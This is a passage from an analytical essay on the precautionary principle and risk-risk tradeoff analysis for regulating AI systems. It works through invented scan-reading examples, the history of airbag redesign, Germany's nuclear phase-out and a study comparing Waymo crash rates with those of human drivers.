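Stewart shows that the conflict lies between the first two. He also weakens the trade-off condition, so that it requires only one pair of options in which the one more likely to end in catastrophe is still an acceptable choice. An invented case shows how the contradiction arises. An electricity company has to choose between two AI systems for running its grid:

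| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Large savings | 10% | 90% |
| Small savings | 89% | 8% |
| Week-long national blackout | 1% | 2% |

The systems have the same possible outcomes, and only the blackout is catastrophic. System B is twice as likely to cause it, which we may suppose counts as sufficiently more likely. If the company thinks B's much better chance of large savings makes up for the extra risk, B is an acceptable choice, but the precaution condition implies that it is not. Someone who thinks no savings could justify the extra risk can replace the savings with lives saved and raise the number until B becomes acceptable, which leads to the same contradiction.

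In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects three of Peterson's assumptions. Peterson's theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. For example, the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. Stewart replies that the list can be vague and provisional, and that the principle has no interesting use if nobody can say what might go wrong. He seems right about bans, since a regulator who cannot describe any threat has no basis for deciding what to ban. His reply is less convincing for general safeguards such as gradual release, which can limit harms nobody foresaw.

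Boyer-Kassem also objects that the trade-off condition puts catastrophes and ordinary benefits on a single scale, which supporters of precaution deny is possible. Stewart's version avoids this objection because it needs no common scale, only one case in which a benefit justifies a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe. To escape the contradiction, a supporter must hold that no benefit, however large, could justify such an increase, which few people believe.

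Finally, Boyer-Kassem denies that Peterson's precaution condition captures the principle, because it compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. It would therefore favour an option with five separate possible catastrophes, each with a 1% chance, over one with a single possible catastrophe at 2%. Stewart avoids the problem by applying the condition only to options with one possible catastrophe each, and the contradiction remains even then.

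The theorem is therefore a good argument against always giving priority to a lower chance of catastrophe, but it is compatible with doing so sometimes. Stewart describes a two-step way to do this. Suppose experts put the chance of serious harm from an AI system between 1% and 8%. Full use is worth 5 units if the harm does not occur and −100 if it does. Restricted use is worth 2 or −20, and refusing the system is worth 0 either way.

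| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 3.95 | −3.40 |
| Restricted use | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The first step keeps only the options that are best under at least one of the experts' estimates. This eliminates refusal, because restricted use is better throughout the range. The second step compares the remaining options, each under its least favourable estimate, and selects the best, which is restricted use. Precaution is used only to choose between options that ordinary cost-benefit analysis has left open.

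### Replies to the paralysis objection

Supporters of strong precaution have several answers to Sunstein. The philosopher Per Sandin argues that a precaution is always against a particular danger, which depends on the context. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even though heavy antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria. If regulators consider only the danger in question, the principle no longer gives contradictory advice. But Steel sees no justification for ignoring antibiotic resistance, especially when regulators are setting policy for all patients. By Sandin's reasoning, a health agency discussing software errors could call a ban on diagnostic software precautionary, but it would avoid the contradiction only by ignoring patients who died waiting for a doctor to read their scans.

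A second proposal adds a de minimis threshold, a minimum that a threat must reach before the principle applies. This keeps far-fetched fears from justifying bans. But as Steel points out, it does not help when the dangers of the ban also reach the threshold, and those are the cases Sunstein had in mind.

Other writers appeal to the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which would make releasing a dangerous product worse than withholding a useful one. Steel replies that a ban is a government action, so any deaths it causes also count as harm done. His reply applies less well to a hospital that merely declines to buy the software, although a hospital also has a duty to treat its patients.

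Sachs accuses Sunstein of attacking a caricature of the principle. In Sachs's version, regulation applies by default to activities that pose serious threats, even if scientists do not fully understand those threats, and the proponent can lift the restriction by showing that the risk is acceptable. American drug approval already works this way. A manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before anyone may sell it, but does not have to prove that the risk is zero. Legislators decide what a proponent must show, for example that the activity will do no substantial harm or that its benefits outweigh its risks. The default restriction can also be milder than a ban, such as a warning label or a limit on where people may use the product.

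The main advantage of this arrangement is that it produces information. If the government has to prove that a product is dangerous, the manufacturer gains by not testing it. Sachs reports that in 2011 basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the American market. AI developers who are free to release a system unless somebody proves it harmful can likewise profit from not knowing its error rate. Requiring them to show that rate before release makes them measure it.

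Sachs argues persuasively that strong precaution need not mean zero risk. But a burden of proof does not by itself resolve the conflict Sunstein described, because he also uses drug approval as an example of a precaution that can cause deaths. Deciding who must supply the evidence does not settle how much evidence is worth waiting for. Sachs accepts that regulation can cause such harms and wants legislators to identify them before they pass a law. The law would still have to include some way to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of going ahead.

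### Testing a ban on a medical AI

Steel tries to build that comparison into the principle through proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He defines proportionality by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that among consistent precautions, regulators should prefer the less costly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have regulators choose a version by first setting a safety target and treating failure to meet it as the damage condition. They would then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle is consistent.

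Suppose software reads brain scans at night in hospitals with no radiologist on duty. Good studies show that 12 patients a year die because the software wrongly clears them and a doctor sends them home. The same studies show that without the software, 30 patients a year die waiting for a radiologist. A regulator proposes a ban, citing the rule that nobody may adopt a policy if good evidence shows that it will cause ten or more deaths a year. The rule forbids both the software and the ban, so the ban fails the consistency test. With a threshold of 20 deaths, the rule would forbid only the ban, and no threshold would make it forbid the software but allow the ban.

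If the software caused 40 deaths a year instead of 12, a threshold of 35 would do that. Therefore, when the evidence is equally good on both sides, a ban can pass the test only if the software does more harm than its absence. For measured harms, Steel's version of precaution gives much the same answer as a comparative standard.

Uneven evidence creates a problem. Suppose doctors suspect that waiting causes deaths, but nobody has counted them. A rule that requires good evidence of harm would then forbid the software and allow the ban, even if waiting kills more people. A regulator could pass the consistency test by neglecting to study the effects of its own policy. Steel's more basic requirement is that uncertainty must not excuse inaction in the face of a serious threat. Deaths from waiting are a serious threat too, so a regulator who suspects them should investigate before imposing the ban,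 or at least while it is in force.

A milder precaution may be better than either a ban or unrestricted use. For example, an on-call radiologist could check each scan the software has cleared before the patient is sent home. If this prevented nine of the 12 deaths without causing dangerous delays, it would pass the consistency test. The cheapest arrangement that was equally effective would then be preferable on grounds of efficiency.

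### Known errors and uncertain harm

In the night-time hospitals, the regulator knew how many patients the software would harm. The precautionary principle is meant for decisions made without such knowledge. Rio concerns what governments may do without full scientific certainty, and Wingspread concerns threats whose causes science has not fully established. Boyer-Kassem reports the general view that the principle does not apply when precise quantitative predictions are possible. He also cites the risk researcher Terje Aven, who thinks it applies only when scientists have no accurate model for predicting the consequences. Aven's condition is stricter because missing probabilities alone do not meet it.

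The precautionary principle applies when there is scientific doubt about a possible harm. The European Union's ban on antibiotics in animal feed is an example, because nobody had proved that resistant bacteria passed from animals to people. A well-measured error rate does not create that kind of doubt. If scan-reading software missed 2% of cancers in a large trial, and the trial's cases resembled the hospital's own, the hospital knows that the software will miss cancers and roughly how many.

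Precaution differs from ordinary prevention in allowing regulators to act on less evidence than they would normally need. A defender of the zero-error standard might argue that if a merely possible harm can justify a restriction, a harm that is certain should justify it all the more. Certainty does exceed the minimum evidence that precaution requires, but permission to act on less evidence makes no difference once regulators have what they would normally need. They can still act against a known harm for the usual reasons, but then they have to consider how large it is and what would be lost by preventing it. A critic who wants to ban the software because of the 2% needs a further premise that precaution does not supply, such as the general ban on foreseeable harm from the zero-error argument.

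The remedy does not fit a known error rate either. Sachs describes strong precaution as a default hold that lasts until the proponent shows that the risk is acceptable, which includes providing a good measurement of the error rate. Once the hospital has that measurement, it makes no sense to hold the software back to wait for it. If the proponent had to show that there would be no misses, the hold would never end, and the rule would be a zero-error standard. Sachs rejects such a rule, as does the European Commission's 2000 guidance on the principle, which Sunstein quotes as stating that risk "can rarely be reduced to zero".

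Some versions of the principle draw the line less sharply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel's version and a similar one by the economist Alan Randall can be adjusted to whatever regulators know, including rough probabilities. This is sensible because most real estimates fall between exact knowledge and none. It makes precaution a matter of degree, with a smaller role as measurements improve.

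### Where doubt returns

An error rate covers only the errors that somebody has measured. A system can have a well-known rate of common errors, which the hospital should compare with the alternatives. The same system can also pose other dangers that are still uncertain enough to call for precaution.

One source of doubt is a new setting, such as a second hospital with older scanners or different patients. That hospital could run the software on local scans for a few months without showing doctors the results, then compare those results with the doctors' own readings and with later diagnoses. This trial would sacrifice far less than a permanent ban and would measure how accurate the software is at that hospital.

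Rare, severe failures are harder to deal with, because an average error rate mostly reflects common errors. An AI agent that handles 99.9% of refunds correctly might still delete the whole customer database, and a clean test cannot rule that out. Waiting for the failure to happen would defeat the purpose of precaution, so regulators need another way to tell serious threats from fanciful ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik proposes that they ask whether a threat is scientifically plausible, using signs such as precedent, analogy and fit with what scientists already know. A plausible threat can still be very unlikely. If an agent has permission to delete the database, the threat that it will do so is plausible, and removing the permission gives up little. The decision is harder when the only effective remedy is to give up the system, and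 it then depends on how bad the worst outcome would be.

Other harms may take years to appear, and the software may have effects that nobody has thought to look for, as chlorofluorocarbons did. Doctors who rely on software to read scans could gradually become worse at reading them unaided, and a six-month trial would not show the decline. The hospital can have its doctors read a sample of scans each month without the software and track their accuracy. Randall thinks a precaution should give some protection while producing evidence about the threat, and this measure does both.

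Refusing the system leaves some of this doubt in place, because a hospital short of radiologists cannot be sure of the long-run effects of continuing without it. Critics of precaution also argue that technology becomes safer through trial and error, which a ban would prevent. A staged release partly addresses both concerns. A few hospitals use the system first and report its failures, and regulators then decide whether to let more hospitals use it.

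## How risk-risk tradeoff analysis compares the options

Restricting an AI system can cause harm as well as prevent it. Risk-risk tradeoff analysis is a method of counting both. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, developed it for American health and environmental rules. An analyst starts with the target risk, which a regulator wants to reduce, and then looks for countervailing risks, which the restriction creates or increases.

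Risk-risk tradeoffs are familiar to doctors, who expect treatments to have side effects. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites a study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, which found that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays. About one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Doctors still treat people despite such figures, and Wiener likewise thinks regulation has done more good than harm overall. He wants regulators to look for the side effects of their rules as doctors look for those of drugs.

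### Four types of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener classify tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of their book, sets out the four resulting types. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Harm | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same group | A hospital bans scan-reading software because it misses cancers, and the radiologists who replace it miss other cancers |
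| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same group | A regulator makes the software flag more scans so that it misses fewer cancers, and more of the patients have needless biopsies |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Different group | A city bars driverless taxis from its centre, and the taxis move to the suburbs and hit pedestrians there |
| Risk transformation | Different kind | Different group | A video site stops using AI to remove violent films because it also deletes harmless ones, and the staff who take over suffer from watching the violence |

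In each case the countervailing risk may be smaller than the reduction in the target risk, or it may be larger and make matters worse. An example of substitution comes from England, where officials switched tonsil operations to single-use instruments because they feared that reusable ones could spread the human form of mad cow disease. According to *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016), the new instruments led to several hundred extra cases of bleeding and one death, and officials reversed the decision within a year.

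The types help to explain which risks regulators overlook. A hospital that bans software and then misses more cancers can find the offset in its own records, but the city that bars the taxis may never count the accidents in the suburbs because they happen outside its area. Esty reports that Graham and Wiener call the people affected in such cases an "omitted voice" because they have no part in the decision. Graham and Wiener also blame narrow mandates, which can lead or even require an agency to ignore side effects, and the habit of reacting to recent, visible disasters.

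Once analysts have found the risks, they have to weigh the expected harm on each side, how reliable the estimates are, whether the harm will come soon or decades later, and who will bear it. Esty notes that Graham and Wiener raise this last question when risks fall on disadvantaged groups, as when a well-organised town keeps out a waste incinerator and a less influential one gets it.

Wiener would choose the option whose reduction in the target risk most exceeds the countervailing risk it adds. He rejects both "do no harm", which would forbid every side effect, and the policy of ignoring side effects. He would also weigh the time and money needed to look for further side effects against the harm of missing them.

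### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A screening service reads 100,000 scans, of which 1,000 show cancer. Its human readers miss 200 of these cancers, and an AI system reading the same scans misses 120.

| | AI finds | AI misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers find | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Human readers miss | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The AI finds 110 cancers that the human readers missed and misses 30 that they would have found, so it finds 80 more overall. It also increases false recalls, in which the service calls healthy people back for further tests, from 4,000 to 5,000.

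Let a missed cancer count as 1 unit of harm and a false recall as 0.01. Replacing the human readers with the AI then changes expected harm by

−80 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = −80 + 10 = −70 units

Total harm falls from 240 units to 170. A regulator considering a ban on the AI would reverse the calculation. The target risk is then the 30 newly missed cancers and the 1,000 extra false recalls, which together count as 40 units of harm. The countervailing risk is the 110 cancers that only the AI would have found. The ban would prevent 40 units of harm and cause 110, a net increase of 70.

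The result depends on how bad a false recall is compared with a missed cancer. If its relative severity is s, the change in expected harm from using the AI is −80 + 1,000s, which is zero when s is 0.08. Below that value the AI does less harm, and above it the human readers do. Preferring the human readers on these grounds therefore means treating a missed cancer as less than 12.5 times as bad as a false recall. Someone could defend a ratio that low by showing that false recalls often lead to unnecessary surgery, or that many of the missed cancers grow too slowly to make anyone ill. Unlike a general complaint that the AI makes mistakes, such a claim gives doctors and patients something specific to discuss.

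If the counts came from a single trial of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the true gain would be about 57 to 103 cancers. Ignoring chance variation in the false recalls, the severity above which the analysis no longer favors the AI would then lie between about 0.06 and 0.10. A severity of 0.01 is well below that range, so the case for the AI does not depend on the exact counts.

Both the AI and the human readers fail a zero-error standard for missed cancers, so the standard gives the service no reason to prefer the one that misses 80 fewer.

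The four types do not give this example a single classification. The ban would protect 30 patients but leave 110 others worse off. That is a risk offset if all the screened patients count as one group, and a risk transfer if the 30 and the 110 count as separate groups. The total is the same either way, and it does not settle whether the 30 patients whom the AI newly fails have special grounds for complaint. The calculation also assumes that, under a ban, the service's present readers would read every scan and could do so without delay.

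### Airbags that killed children

American cars began to have airbags in the 1980s. By late 1996, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, including 1,500 drivers. Its investigators had also found 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child and one in which a passenger airbag killed an adult. Wiener reports that driver airbags had killed 19 drivers.

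Airbags had therefore saved more than 30 people for each one they killed. Passenger airbags had a much worse record, saving 164 people and killing 32. According to NHTSA's *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, the passengers they saved were adults and teenagers, while nearly all those they killed were children. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in *Safety Recommendation* (1997) that these children had died in crashes they would otherwise have survived.

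A zero-error standard would have required carmakers to remove the airbags, and many more adults would have died. A regulator who looked only at the totals might have left the airbags as they were. NHTSA kept them and tried to reduce the harm to children. It adopted stronger warning labels and allowed dealers to fit an on-off switch for qualifying owners. It also let carmakers certify their airbags with a sled test instead of a barrier crash test, which made it easier to sell less forceful designs. Carmakers redesigned their airbags for the 1998 and 1999 models, often by removing some of the propellant that inflates them.

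Wiener, writing as these changes began, expected weaker airbags to kill fewer children but save fewer adults. He pictured the choice as a curve, the risk protection frontier, which shows the most protection a society can achieve against one risk for each level of protection against another. Weakening the airbags would move society along the curve. A "smart" airbag that protected both groups better would shift the curve outward, an improvement he called "risk-superior".

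Contrary to what he expected, adults were no more likely to die in frontal crashes with the redesigned airbags than with the old ones. Fewer children died in the front seat, although wider use of child restraints may explain part of that. The first airbags had apparently been more forceful than adults needed. By NHTSA's count, confirmed deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 crashes to nine in 2003 crashes, with four more unconfirmed for 2003. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 7,585 people by October 2001.

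The regulator could do this because it recorded who had died and how. An analyst with only the net figure of about 1,600 lives saved would have had no reason to look for a better airbag. Developers of scan-reading software can learn the same way from the 30 newly missed cancers, for example by checking whether those scans came from one type of scanner.

### Replacing Germany's nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, and ten of its 17 reactors had shut by the end of 2017. The target risks were a nuclear accident and the hazards of storing nuclear waste. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the harm done by the power that replaced the closed reactors.

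Jarvis and colleagues used machine learning to predict how much power Germany's other plants would have produced with and without the reactor closures, based on hourly data on demand, fuel prices, weather and each plant's output. They compared the two predictions and found that coal-fired plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. By their main estimate, the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year.

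They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths. The reduction in accident and waste risks was worth about $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if they assumed external costs of nuclear power far above those usual in the literature. Over the 21 years to 2032, the closures would cost about $250 billion, and a disaster on the scale of Fukushima might cost $750 billion. They calculated that the costs and benefits would balance only if Germany faced a one in three chance of such a disaster in that period.

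The real chance was much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If its reactors were as dangerous as average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was below 1%.

The number of deaths is less certain than the direction of the result, since even the lowest estimate is large compared with the expected benefit. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air-quality monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths. They preferred the higher figure because it covered more pollutants. Their 2022 published version put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later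 preprint, attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths to the closures since 2011, or roughly 500 a year.

In Graham and Wiener's terms, the closures come closest to a risk transformation. They replaced a small chance of a radiation disaster with steady deaths from lung and heart disease, many of them among people living near coal plants. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the policy. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that this is partly because people can see a nuclear accident and know its cause, but cannot easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

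Expected cost also leaves out any special aversion to disasters. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that aversion to risk could justify the closures, but only if it were extremely strong.

### Side effects that do good

Restrictions can also have good side effects. In 2002, Rascoff and Revesz argued in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that the method ignores these by definition, because analysts using it look for countervailing risks but not for what the paper calls ancillary benefits. One of their examples is the American limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who counts a rule's unintended harms but not its unintended benefits will reject some rules that do more good than harm.

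Rascoff and Revesz also thought American institutions made the bias worse. The White House office that reviewed new regulations had a reputation for opposing them, and so paid more attention to their harmful side effects. Courts reviewing an agency's decision tended to do the same.

Lofstedt and Schlag agree that most studies of risk tradeoffs, including the case studies in Graham and Wiener's book, have concentrated on the harms. They reply that the method does not require this, quoting later work in which Wiener asks analysts to count "both ancillary harms and ancillary benefits". They add that regulators already exaggerate the benefits of their own rules, so it is reasonable for researchers to concentrate on the risks. As evidence, they cite a 2013 Swedish chemicals bill whose official assessment predicted that tougher rules would stimulate innovation but considered no risk tradeoffs.

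The last part of this reply is weak. If a regulator overstates the benefits, the estimate should be corrected, since a second biased study will cancel the first only by luck. The rest of the reply succeeds, because an analyst can include ancillary benefits in the calculation. Rascoff and Revesz themselves present their proposal as a complement to risk tradeoff analysis.

In the scan-reading example, a ban on the AI might have the ancillary benefit of keeping radiologists in practice. A fair comparison has to include that benefit, but it would change the result only if it outweighed 70 missed cancers for every 100,000 scans. The comparison also has to include any ancillary benefits of letting the AI take over, which might give radiologists more time with patients.

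### How often the tradeoffs are real

Anyone who dislikes a rule can imagine a side effect that would make it harmful. In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner (2008) examined many published examples of risk tradeoffs and concluded that few were real. In some cases the countervailing risk never appeared, and in many others regulators could have avoided it because a safer alternative already existed.

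In one disputed example, critics of an American ban on asbestos warned that substitute brake linings would work less well and that more people would die on the roads. Hansen and colleagues found too little evidence for this. They also questioned the claim that cleaning up toxic waste sites kills workers, calling it hypothetical because nobody had collected figures on deaths and injuries in that work.

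According to Lofstedt and Schlag, Graham and Wiener replied in the same journal and objected to how Hansen and colleagues had selected and classified the cases. They said that their book and a 1991 federal court decision, which discussed the brake example at length, gave the example more support than its critics acknowledged. They also argued that the critics' own data contained many tradeoffs that deserved a regulator's attention.

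Wiener had already conceded part of the criticism in 1998, when he wrote that he did not vouch for every example on his list and that some claims of risk tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated". He used the waste sites to show how this happens. A worker who cleans up a site would otherwise have had another job with its own dangers, so only the difference in danger between the two jobs counts as a countervailing risk.

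The review by Hansen and colleagues gives good reason to distrust well-known examples. It is weaker evidence about how often restrictions cause harm, because they examined cases that somebody had already described as tradeoffs. Such a sample overrepresents dramatic claims and leaves out side effects that nobody noticed. Hansen and Tickner's related study, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, has the same limit. They examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a nonexistent risk, and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

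The two sides disagree less about what regulators should do. Hansen and colleagues reject risk tradeoffs as a general argument against precaution, but say that sound decisions should always consider reasonable tradeoffs. A regulator considering a ban on an AI system would therefore ask for evidence of the countervailing risk as well as of the system's errors. A supplier who says that patients will die without its software should have to show how many cancers the current readers miss. The German study provides better evidence of countervailing risk than the brake example, because its estimates rest on recorded output and pollution after the closures.

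### Options missing from the list

A comparison of two options can miss a third that is better than either. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, Risk-Risk Analysis, and Other 'Cost-Benefit Cousins'* accepts that regulators should attend to well-supported tradeoffs, but argues that analysts often make a choice look forced by the way they frame the problem. It recommends questioning the assumptions that make two goals seem incompatible before deciding which to sacrifice. Similarly, in a survey of the British public that Lofstedt and Schlag describe, many people would accept nuclear power to limit climate change, but respondents preferred to use renewable energy and avoid the choice.

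Wiener answers that the method includes a search for risk-superior options. The redesigned airbags show that such options exist and that a regulator can help create them. But the method offers little help in finding them. Esty complains that Graham and Wiener's main advice to policymakers, to "treat the whole patient", is too abstract to be useful. If nobody proposes a third option, analysts can complete the calculation just as easily without it.

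In the scan-reading example, the service could also have both the AI and a person read every scan, and recall anyone whom either of them flags. Only the 90 cancers that both miss would go unnoticed. There would be at least 5,000 false recalls, if the AI falsely recalled everyone the human readers did, and at most 9,000, if no patient was on both lists. The expected harm would lie between 140 and 180 units, compared with 170 for the AI alone. Double reading would be the best of the three options as long as it caused fewer than 8,000 false recalls. The service can count them by comparing the two lists of recalled patients, which it needs anyway to compare the AI with its staff.

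A third option has to be feasible. Double reading needs as many human readers as the service has now, so it wouldn't help a hospital that wants the AI because it can't find radiologists. Renewable energy was a real option for Germany, but Jarvis and colleagues estimated that even if the nuclear closures had prompted the country to add 30 terawatt-hours of renewable power a year, the cost of the closures would have fallen only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Coal would still have replaced much of the nuclear power in the meantime.

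## Which alternative the system is compared with, and how the comparison is measured

In the screening example, the AI did less harm than the service's current readers, but having the AI and the readers both check every scan might do even less harm. Whether a system passes a comparative standard therefore depends on the baseline. The table adds more invented figures to the example. In it, the AI working alone misses 12 of every 100 cancers.

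| Baseline | Cancers missed per 100 | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| No service | 100 | Is the AI better than leaving the scans unread? |
| The present readers, on average | 20 | Would replacing them find more cancers? |
| Last year's version of the AI | 15 | Is the update an improvement? |
| A careful and competent reader | 14 | Does the AI do what patients may expect of a professional? |
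| A reader working with the AI | 9 | Should the AI replace readers or assist them? |
| The best specialist in the country | 8 | How much room is left for improvement? |

On these figures, the AI does better than every baseline except the best specialist and a reader who uses it, so a supplier and a radiologists' union could each cite a true comparison and reach opposite conclusions.

### The argument for each baseline

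Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how the system compares with the average performance of the people who would otherwise do the work, including the bad ones. A German ethics commission on automated driving proposed a similar net comparison in 2017 when it called for a "positive balance of risks". The right baseline depends on where the system is used and what it replaces. If a hospital buys software for its night shift, the baseline is the doctors who work at night, who may be more tired than their colleagues. If most passengers of a driverless taxi would otherwise have taken the bus, the baseline for their journeys is bus travel.

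The average also hides large differences between people. A driver who never drives drunk or looks at her phone while driving is probably safer than average, so she could increase her own risk by switching to a car that only matches the average. This is one reason to compare a system with a careful and competent human. Another is that people do not excuse each other's carelessness because it is common. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting cannot defend himself by pointing out that many drivers text. But a regulator who insists on comparison with a careful and competent human may reject a system that would reduce total deaths.

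A patient who could have seen the country's best specialist is worse off if she gets the AI instead. Other patients cannot see that specialist, so requiring the AI to match the specialist's results would repeat the mistake Demsetz criticised, which is to compare a real option with an ideal one. Those results are still a useful target for the next version of the AI.

If the readers are staying anyway, the service should compare the AI alone with a reader who uses the AI. The service can't calculate the error rate of a reader using the AI from the separate error rates of the two, because the reader may trust the AI too much or ignore it when it is right. A trial can measure that rate directly by assigning some scans to readers with the AI and others to the AI alone.

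Having no service is a fair baseline only if nobody would do the work without the system, as in a hospital with no radiologist at night. It is the easiest baseline to beat, so a supplier benefits from claiming that it applies. A buyer should ask what the hospital would otherwise do with the same money.

A developer deciding whether to replace a system with a new version can reasonably use the old version as the baseline. This becomes a problem over successive versions if each has to be only about as safe as the one before, or as a rival developer's.

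The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator concerned with total harm needs to compare the system with what would actually happen if it rejected the system. A stricter baseline is more useful for deciding what the supplier must improve, or whether some people could fairly complain about being made worse off.

### Fifty million miles without a driver

Driverless taxis have a long enough record to be compared meaningfully with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published in July 2026 by researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared the crash rate of Waymo's taxis with that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

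The main obstacle was that companies and human drivers report different things. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Dividing each side's reports by its mileage would make the taxis look far worse than they are.

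Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They also removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, and two that had no usable description, which left 736. They read the company's description of each and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the company's name on the side of the car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents and counted both answers as crashes.

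The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving with nobody at the wheel. The researchers calculated the rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and federal estimates of miles driven. Both rates exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
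|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than people did, but adjusting for this barely changes the result. At the human crash rate for each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

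The results differ a good deal between cities. In San Francisco the reduction was 35%, but that figure is based on only 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result, because Waymo had only two crashes there and human drivers would have had about two over the same distance.

The results by road user are even less certain. Waymo's cars hit or were hit by one pedestrian, three cyclists and one motorcyclist.

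| Other party | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate as a multiple of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

All three intervals include 1, so the study does not show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers for any of these groups. City officials concerned mainly with cyclists' safety could not rely on the 68% figure.

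The evidence about how the cars crash is clearer. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the interval for the second figure just includes no difference. The researchers thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes.

### How much the result depends on judgement

The weakest part of the study is the decision about which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, and the result depends heavily on it. In the published counts, Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would give 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate.

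Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 incidents counted. The researchers would then have wrongly dismissed 139 incidents, more than twice as many as they accepted. That seems unlikely, though their own check suggests they made some mistakes. Across all companies, 16% of the incidents they dismissed had some police involvement. If 16% of Waymo's dismissed incidents should have counted, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore much less certain than the confidence interval implies, but it is fairly certain that Waymo's rate is lower.

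The injury figures have a different weakness. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of its 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias and also, reasonably, a possible benefit to the public. The benefit shrinks if empty cars add to traffic. At the rates in the study, though, total crashes would rise only if the taxis drove more than three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

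The areas do not match exactly either. Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco, while the human figures cover a region that includes Oakland. The two groups also drove on different kinds of street. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has the mileage data needed to correct for this difference.

Finally, the result applies to one company. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 crashes that met the same test, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. If companies can choose whether to publish, those with good records have more reason to do so.

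### What a stricter human baseline does to the result

Teoh and colleagues point out that the human crash rate includes crashes by impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They say that comparing a system with how well a person could drive is equally legitimate research, and that more detailed human benchmarks can be calculated. They used the overall human rate partly because it is quicker and easier to work with.

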